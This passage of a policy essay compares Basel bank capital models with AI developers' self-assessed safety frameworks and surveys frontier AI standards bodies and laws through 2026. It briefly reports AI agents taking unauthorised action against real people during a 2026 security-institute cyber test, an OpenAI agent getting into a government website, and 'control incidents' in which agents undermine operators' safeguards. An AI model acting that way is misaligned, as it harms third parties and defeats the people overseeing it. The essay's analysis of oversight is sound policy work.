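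The banks mostly ranked borrowers in the same order but disagreed about how risky each one was. They disagreed most about governments. For many governments, even the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default, the share of a loan that a bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. The capital requirement is proportional to this share, so a bank that estimates it at 50% needs twice as much capital as one that estimates it at 25%.

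The Committee then assumed that each bank had capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets and replaced the bank's risk weights for these kinds of borrower with the median of the group. For 22 of the 32 banks, the capital ratio moved by less than one percentage point. The largest fall was 2.2 points and the largest rise was 1.8. The ratio fell by more than a point at only two banks, so most of the outliers had been more cautious than their peers.

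These results are more favorable to the banks than the German results, but they only compare banks with each other. If all 32 had underestimated their risks by the same amount, they would have appeared to agree perfectly. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk.

Defenders of internal models can cite the same report. Using data on more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit to differences in what the banks owned. Basel II was meant to produce this kind of variation, since a bank that lends to water utilities should need less capital than one that lends to failing airlines.

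The Committee also saw some value in banks using different methods, because if they all used the same model, they might all try to sell the same assets at the same time. The Committee considered stricter limits on banks' estimates, including minimum or even fixed values, but wanted to keep the link between capital and risk.

This defence is most convincing for loans with a long record of defaults. Governments and large banks rarely default, so the banks in the exercise had little data on how much they would lose in a default, a problem that more honest reporting would not have solved. They often adjusted their estimates by expert judgement, and some applied figures from medium-sized companies to very large ones.

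### A limit on what models can save

In December 2017 the Committee kept internal models but limited how far they could reduce a bank's capital requirement. Basel II had begun with a temporary limit of this kind, according to the BIS, the international bank for central banks that hosts the Committee. For banks using the simpler kind of model, that limit started at 95% of the requirement under the 1988 rules and fell to 80% within two years.

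Under the 2017 agreement, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard approach. The total it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure, a limit called the output floor. The 100 million loan has a standard requirement of 8 million, so its floor is 5.8 million.

| Reported default probability | Standard approach | Model alone | Model with full floor |
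|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5% | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that the borrower has no external rating, that the bank holds only the 8% minimum without the extra buffers regulators require, and that the floor applies to each loan. The floor actually applies to the bank's total, so a bank whose models produce high weights for its other loans might not be affected.

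With the floor, reporting 0.5% instead of 1% still saves the bank 1.6 million, down from 1.8 million without it. The floor therefore does little to discourage moderate underreporting, but it removes the incentive to go further, because the bank saves nothing more by reporting less than about 0.55%.

A loan to a company with a true default probability of 0.1% now ties up more than twice as much capital as the model alone would require, and the same amount as a loan to a company at 0.5%. For the safest borrowers, this brings back the flaw in the 1988 rules, which required the same capital for loans of different risk.

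*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital regardless of risk. The Committee already has a leverage ratio of 3%, which requires 3 million in capital for this loan.

Adoption has been slow. The Committee first planned to apply the full floor from 2027 but delayed it by a year during the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU's 2024 regulation set the floor at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level, the floor for the example loan is 4.4 million, too low to have any effect at either 1% or 0.5%.

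The EU also added an exception that depends on the banks' own models. Until the end of 2032, banks can count an unrated company at 65% rather than 100% when they calculate the floor, if they estimate its default probability at 0.5% or less. If a bank estimates 0.5% for the example loan, even the full floor would be about 3.8 million, well below the 5.6 million from its model.

The United Kingdom postponed its version until January 2027. American regulators proposed one in July 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025. The United States needed it less, because a 2010 law already made large banks meet the standard requirement in full as well as the one based on their own models.

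### What carries over to AI developers?

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks that also rely on them to measure their own risks. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, tests whether new models reach it, and promises stronger safeguards for those that do. These safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so the developer gains from a low test result, just as a bank gains from a low estimate of default probability.

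The German evidence suggests that such an incentive can bias results even when nobody lies and a supervisor has approved the method. Developers have plenty of room for judgement, since they decide how hard testers should try to draw out a capability, which tools the model can use during the test and what score counts as dangerous. The incentive may also be stronger near a threshold. A bank saves a little capital with each small reduction in its estimate, whereas a developer whose model falls just short of a threshold can avoid a whole set of safeguards.

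Developers also control more of the process than banks do. Banks supplied the estimates, but the Committee set the formula and the level of safety. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can change the test, the threshold or the safeguards that follow.

A firm that measures its own risk doesn't always do so in its own favour. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that they were necessary. In the same month, however, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Banks had no comparable reason to overstate their risks, so the direction of any bias is less certain for AI developers than for banks.

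Two of the Basel Committee's methods could be useful for AI. One is to have several companies assess the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Like the 2013 exercise, such comparisons can reveal an unusually lenient tester but not an error that everybody shares. The other method is to compare companies' assessments with a more independent measure. External auditors or a common test written by somebody else could provide one, as credit ratings seem to have done for German banks.

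The other method is a floor, in this case a set of safeguards that apply regardless of the developer's own test results. Regulators would need a simple trigger that companies cannot easily adjust. One possible trigger is the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Like the 1988 risk weights, this threshold is easy to check but crude, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different capabilities.

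The comparison fails because a bank's risk estimates can be checked against actual defaults. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans and reports an annual default probability of 0.5% for each. It should see about 50 defaults a year. If the true figure is 1%, it will see about 100, and after several years the bank can no longer plausibly blame bad luck.

Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of its model causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% under the developer's estimate and 99.0% under the true figure, so ten years without one would provide almost no evidence of which figure is right.

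Developers can check some of their other estimates. For example, they could predict how often users will get past a safeguard and publish how the prediction turned out, much as drug companies had to for their forecasts about rat studies. But getting from these results to the probability of a catastrophe takes judgement, and there is no agreed formula. The nearest equivalent in the banking exercise was lending to governments, which rarely default, and banks disagreed most about those loans.

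Capital also works differently from a safeguard on an AI model. A bank that underestimates a risk still has some capital to absorb the loss, and the Committee required extra capital to allow for such mistakes. A developer could not make up for a pandemic by setting money aside, so its safeguards have to prevent the harm.

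## Can committees keep up with a fast-moving technology?

AI developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds. A committee could write shared ones, but the models may change before its members agree. For earlier technologies, expert groups took one to seven years to agree on their main text.

| Case | Start | Main text agreed | Later revision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD biotechnology guidance | 1983 | 1986 | Further guidance in 1992 | European directives in 1990, partly on the same principles |
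| OECD cryptography guidelines | 1996 | 1997 | None | None |
| Budapest Convention | 1996 | 2001 | Protocols in 2003 and 2022 | In force from 2004 for states that ratify |
| Basel II | 1999 | 2004 | 2010 and 2017 | EU law from 2007 |
| OECD nanomaterials work | 2006 | 2013 | Test methods from 2017 | EU chemical rules from 2020 |
| JARUS drone method | 2015, when the EU's aviation agency proposed the category of flights | 2017 | 2019 and 2024 | Accepted under EU drone rules from 2019 |
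| EU standard on AI quality management | 2023 | 2026 | None yet | Presumption of conformity from October 2026 |

The cryptography group was the fastest, partly because it left the dispute over police access unresolved. Other groups had to settle such disputes or wait until someone knew the answer.

### Nanomaterials: what should a laboratory measure?

Nanomaterials consist of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Manufacturers put titanium dioxide particles of this size in sunscreen and silver ones in socks. A substance that is harmless in coarse grains may behave differently at this size, for instance by reaching deeper into the lungs. In September 2006 the OECD's chemicals committee set up the Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials, whose tasks included finding out whether existing safety tests worked for these materials.

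The working party started a shared testing programme in November 2007. Governments and companies divided more than a dozen materials among themselves and planned to test each for about 60 properties and effects. The OECD published the results for 11 of the materials in 2015.

One difficulty was how to measure a dose. Toxicologists usually measure it by weight, but a gram of particles 10 nanometres wide has 100 times the surface area of a gram of particles 1,000 nanometres wide, and contains a million times as many particles. If the harm comes from reactions on the surface, two doses of equal weight can have very different effects.

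It was hard even to say which powders were nanomaterials. Suppose a powder contains ten particles 50 nanometres wide for every one that is 500 nanometres wide. By number, 91% of the particles are nanoscale, but they make up only 1% of the weight. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting particles and classifying a powder as a nanomaterial if at least half were nanoscale. Many laboratories couldn't do this reliably. A common instrument estimates size from scattered light, and large particles scatter so much more light that they hide the small ones. An electron microscope shows individual particles, but they stick together, and someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

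Clumping also interfered with the safety tests. A standard test on water fleas relies on the chemical dissolving and staying at a steady concentration. Nanoparticles may clump and sink instead, so two laboratories that stir the same powder differently can expose the animals to different doses.

In September 2013, OECD governments recommended applying existing chemical laws to nanomaterials, with adaptations, rather than writing separate ones. They also agreed to accept each other's test data on nanomaterials, as they already did for other chemicals. They could agree on this without solving the measurement problems. The OECD adopted a test method for how particles disperse in water in 2017, and one for particle size only in 2022, 16 years after the working party began. By then, EU law had for two years required companies to supply specific information on nanomaterials.

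A different voting rule would have helped little, because laboratories had to develop the methods and compare results. Leaving room for change did help. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) credit the success of NanoDefine, a European project on identifying nanomaterials, to a software tool that its developers could update. The tool later accommodated the Commission's revised definition.

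### Drones: start roughly and revise

Drone regulators also lacked data, since nobody had good statistics on how often small drones fail. JARUS, a group national aviation authorities formed in 2007, used rough categories instead. Its Specific Operations Risk Assessment covers flights that are riskier than a hobbyist's but don't need a drone certified like an airliner.

Suppose a hospital wants to send blood samples across farmland to a laboratory. The drone is 2 metres wide, weighs 20 kilograms and flies at 25 metres per second, below 120 metres and out of its pilot's sight. Under the 2019 edition, the operator works through these steps:

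1. Find the ground risk. A table gives a score of 4 for a drone of this size flying out of sight over sparsely populated land. Over a town it would be 6.
2. Adjust the score for safeguards. A parachute that tests have shown to work takes off one point, which leaves 3. An operator without an adequate emergency plan has to add a point.
3. Find the air risk, in one of four classes from a to d. Low flights over countryside outside controlled airspace are normally in class b, which means that the operator must be able to detect about half of the aircraft nearby.
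4. Combine the two in a second table, which gives an assurance level from I to VI. A ground risk of 3 and air risk b give level II. Without the parachute, the flight would be at level III.
5. Meet 24 safety objectives, as strictly as the level demands. At level II the operator describes its own competence and shows through flight tests or simulations that its procedures work. At level III an independent body also audits the operator and checks the procedures.

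The operator must also show that the drone is unlikely to stray into busier areas, and the national authority then decides whether to allow the flight.

The 2019 edition did not define a "sparsely populated" area by number of people, so two authorities could score the same flight differently. The 2024 edition replaced the phrase with bands of population density. The ground risk over the farmland still starts at 4 if 30 people live on each square kilometre, but it starts at 5 if 200 do. The parachute then only lowers it to 4, so the flight needs level III unless the operator can claim another reduction, for example because most people are indoors. JARUS also cut the 24 objectives to 17 and made the emergency plan part of the required procedures instead of counting it in the score. The EU's aviation agency accepted the new edition in 2025.

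JARUS could reasonably publish a rough first edition because authorities still reviewed flights individually and a wrong score would usually endanger few people. Regulators could also learn from crashes and near misses which scores to correct. Starting with a rough standard is riskier when millions of people begin using a product on the same day.

### Artificial intelligence: deadlines before drafts

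CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023 and set an optimistic deadline of April 2025, 23 months later. The average European standard takes six years, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal aims to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledges that the standards bodies reported significant delays in September 2024. In April 2025 the bodies said the work would run into 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. Two months later the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The standards bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Three weeks after it passed, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support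 of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, gave the new deadline as August 2026.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that the working groups would still see these drafts and could make final comments. Each draft would then go to a public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties respond. If the result was positive, the committee would skip the formal vote and leave any remaining comments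 for the next version.

The boards called the measures exceptional and hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026. Several key people involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

By Hennessy and Mügge's count, JTC 21 had published or was working on 40 standards by November 2025, 31 of them meant to become harmonised. EN 18286, on quality management, was still the only harmonised one in October 2026. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it if the rest are late.

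EU legislators also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The standards were missing, and member states had not finished setting up the authorities to enforce the Act.

According to Mondaq, the duties will apply to systems already in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The postponement may therefore let a company that starts selling recruitment software in 2027 avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes. Linking the duties to the standards also gives companies that dislike the duties a reason to prolong the drafting, although the delays can be explained without assuming that any company did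 so.

### Disagreement or missing knowledge?

In its 2025 presentation, the committee's secretariat said the delays occurred because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. These causes need different remedies, since a majority vote can end a disagreement but can't establish whether a test works.

Work on EN 18286 was slow mainly because of disagreement and procedure. Companies have used quality management systems, the standard's subject, for decades, and no experiment could have settled the committee's long dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

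The later stages took almost a year. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, 29 months after the Commission's request, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not use the shortcut. Adoption and the Commission's assessment took another four months. The process took about 41 months from request to legal effect, which is quick for a European standard but was too slow for the law's timetable.

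Codex's 20-year deadlock over rBST, the milk hormone, is an even clearer case of disagreement, since governments already had the scientific assessments.

Measuring bias in AI is harder because experts lack knowledge as well as agreement. If software picks job applicants for interview, a tester can compare the shares of men and women it selects. But a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text for thousands of purposes, and its developer may update it every few months. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of fairness for all of these uses. A committee could set a standard sooner by voting now, but that standard might measure the wrong thing.

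The two causes reinforce each other, since weak evidence gives every side more room to argue. Wider participation also slows the work. Roberts and Ziosi heard that newcomers reopened points on which a committee had nearly agreed, often because they couldn't attend regularly. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to get comfortable with the process. JTC 21's small drafting group avoids this delay by relying on people who already know the procedure, but these are disproportionately people whose employers pay them to attend.

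### Should formal bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. They chose a varied group that included people who write standards, people in competing organisations, and users in government and business. Their questions centred on one case, harmful bias in large language models.

The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, and thought that governments and industry respected the main standards bodies. They saw three obstacles besides low adoption.

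- **Values:** Committees are used to settling technical questions, but fairness depends on law and ethics. Under an American rule of thumb, for example, an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.
- **Participation:** Civil society, small companies and poorer countries struggle to take part. One interviewee contrasted well-paid representatives of large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who can barely manage five. But OpenAI and several other leading AI developers were largely absent, and preferred faster, less formal bodies.
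- **Speed:** An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, such as approving a specification that an outside organisation has written, but these are still slow compared with AI development. They also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get their own text approved.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. One was for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. They rejected this because safety standards, unlike internet ones, need outside pressure. Another was for formal bodies to use their faster procedures more often, but this might weaken the consensus that gives their standards authority, and the bodies would still be slower than their rivals.

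They preferred to divide the work. Formal bodies would cover "trailing-edge" matters, meaning established problems and general processes. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would handle "leading-edge" matters, such as detailed methods for testing the newest models. For instance, an ISO standard could require a developer to test a model for bias before release and record the results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, could supply the test and replace it when models changed, without anyone reopening the standard.

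This would suit some of the earlier cases. Governments agreed on how to regulate nanomaterials nine years before they agreed on a common test for particle size, and both agreements were useful. But whoever writes the test also decides much of what the standard requires. If the benchmark covers bias against women but not bias against disabled people, a developer can meet the standard without checking for the latter.

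Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents all of AI governance, and they do not report how many interviewees held each view. They support their proposal more with argument than with examples of such partnerships working. They found weak links between standards bodies and government AI institutes, so the division of labour they recommend barely existed when they wrote.

### When early practice becomes the rule

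The main objection to leaving new issues to informal bodies is that their methods may become fixed before outsiders have a say. Faveri and colleagues argue that incompatible systems are much harder to align once people depend on them. In 1865, delegates from 20 countries avoided this problem by agreeing on common telegraph rules while the network was still growing.

However, early formal rules can become a burden. In 2007 the EU adopted INSPIRE, a detailed set of rules for sharing environmental data, designed for datasets that rarely changed. The rules did not work well with later sensors that sent continuous readings, and the Netherlands had to build expensive software to connect its air quality systems. Faveri and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on definitions and measurements early but make them easy to revise. They chose only a few cases, mostly about making systems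 work together, so the cases are weaker evidence about safety rules.

Bank regulators got a workable rule quickly by using the banks' own method, but they took 20 years to change it. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating value at risk, the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on its worst days. Other large banks were using similar models, and in 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use such models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading risks. Value at risk doesn't show how large the losses on the worst days could be, which matters a great deal to depositors and taxpayers, but the Committee did not agree on a replacement until 2016.

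Something similar could happen with AI because of how the EU defines the "state of the art", which its standards must take into account. The Commission's 2025 request describes it as technical capability based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice". If only a few developers test advanced models, their methods may become accepted practice because there are no others. JTC 21's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 has shown how hard it is to change an inherited text.

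JTC 21's emergency procedure could have the same effect. People who object to a draft during the enquiry may have to wait until the second version for changes. The committee plans to start on that version immediately, but companies will have built their compliance systems around the first by the time the second is ready.

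## Who writes safety standards for frontier AI now?

JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but no single committee writes them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early December 2026, more than a dozen public, private and mixed bodies had issued rules, guidance or pledges for these models, or planned to. Few of these texts are binding, and even those leave many details to developers.

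AI developers wrote the first safety standards for frontier models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. European officials and California legislators then built their own texts around such policies.

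### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. It gives little detail on how, so the European Commission arranged for a code of practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, drafted it in four working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

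The groups started in September 2024 and the code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. This was still much faster than the work on EN 18286, partly because the chairs decided which comments to accept without needing consensus among the participants.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most powerful models. A company that signs it agrees to:

- write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each;
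- assess at least four dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people;
- let independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified testers;
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

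Each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. Unlike Basel II, the code has no common formula to turn a company's estimates into safeguards.

Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and must show its compliance another way.

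Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines. The fines are for breaking the Act rather than the code. The code is meant to be temporary, since a harmonised standard for these models could eventually replace it.

### California's law

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, so American states have acted first. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill and asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended that the state make companies disclose more about their safety practices and then check those claims. Three months later the legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Its author had amended it to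 follow the report, which suggests that the academics had influence, but he also needed a bill that the governor would sign.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. All frontier developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

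The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company has probably complied if it publishes a weak framework and follows it, but it can face a penalty if it publishes a strict one and breaks it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and acting too early could entrench bad policies. They point out that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have already followed California with similar frameworks.

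The same small group advises governments, studies the laws and works for the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's group and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The UK's institute: advice without orders

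The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The institute signed agreements in 2026 to work with Microsoft, Australia's own institute and Germany.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices that the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute wants to work these out with developers and others, and thinks the results could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It argues that existing practices have fallen behind partly because some risks now appear during development, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

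Organisations that test dangerous AI models evidently need safety standards too. During one of the AI Security Institute's own cyber tests in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued the attack.

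Voluntary access is also easy to lose. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers. It had reversed its position by mid-October, according to a *Telegraph* story cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

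British ministers have left open the possibility of a law. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out making it compulsory, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. In October, he announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He had not yet settled many of the details.

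### A smaller American centre

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

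CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

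In July, CAISSI and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI's reports on AI systems had stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

The centre still writes guidance. On 16 October it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices cover what a developer should do if an AI agent breaks its limits during training or testing, from shutting it down to notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a consortium led by NIST commented on the text. OpenAI belongs to this consortium, so developers had at least a way to comment on the draft.

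The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident somebody attacks a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. Developers should set up their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

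It is unclear how voluntary this reporting is. A week before the practices came out, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models.

### Cooperation between countries

Governments founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is an information-sharing transgovernmental network, whose members compare testing methods but have no power to make developers use them.

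China is not a member, but Chinese and foreign specialists work together elsewhere. In November 2026 a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and several European organisations. The report assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. The report proposes shared methods but doesn't set a standard.

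### Australia's planned regulator

Australia wants to go further than advice. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
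- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government had not published a bill, a start date or a definition of a frontier company, according to law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

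A parliamentary committee had recommended all six duties less than a month earlier. The government was also responding to a scandal over an OpenAI agent that had got into a government website with health statistics. Its review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time. The review also suggested exploring limits on how authorities could use a company's own disclosures against it. The government accepted this suggestion in principle, but its plan for the new law doesn't mention such limits. Without them, a developer might hesitate to report a near miss that nobody else knows about.

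### Formal standards for frontier risks

The American standards organisation INCITS has started work on a standard specifically for frontier AI. Its project 594202x will produce a framework for managing risks such as new cyber or biological threats, from identification onwards. ANSI, which accredits INCITS, invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part on 16 June 2026 (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

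INCITS also coordinates American participation in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, so its text could become the American proposal for an international standard. ISO and IEC already have general AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. Neither is specific to frontier models. A company can use both to organise its work, but they don't include a method for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

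### What the developers are writing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is closely involved in the INCITS project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, publicly endorsed the work and was due to chair a discussion of it at ANSI's July conference. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how developers test their models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers emerging industry practices for checking whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways. It describes current practice rather than setting requirements. The Forum acknowledged in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the science of measuring AI safety was still relatively immature. These reports have no legal force, but they give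 a standards committee a starting point, much as J.P. Morgan's method did for bank regulators.

The Appia Foundation plans to work on the next step, checking whether a company follows a standard. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and other frameworks into criteria that an outside assessor can use. For example, if a standard requires "adequate" protection against model theft, Appia could specify which documents an assessor should read and which tests to run, so that a customer or government in another country could rely on the result. This is OpenAI's description of its own project, and it mostly covers intentions.

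A third project has attracted more attention. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with other large AI companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

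Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. None of the three appears to have announced the body's launch.

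The model for the proposed AI body is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. By law, nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency approves its rules. The companies behind the proposal have not explained what powers the AI body would have over its members, and without a law they couldn't force a rival to join.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals may break it by agreeing on how to release products. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because the leading companies might use new rules to keep out competitors.

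### Pledges by governments and companies together

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most of the work to the companies. It is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to set dates. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they agreed:

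| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
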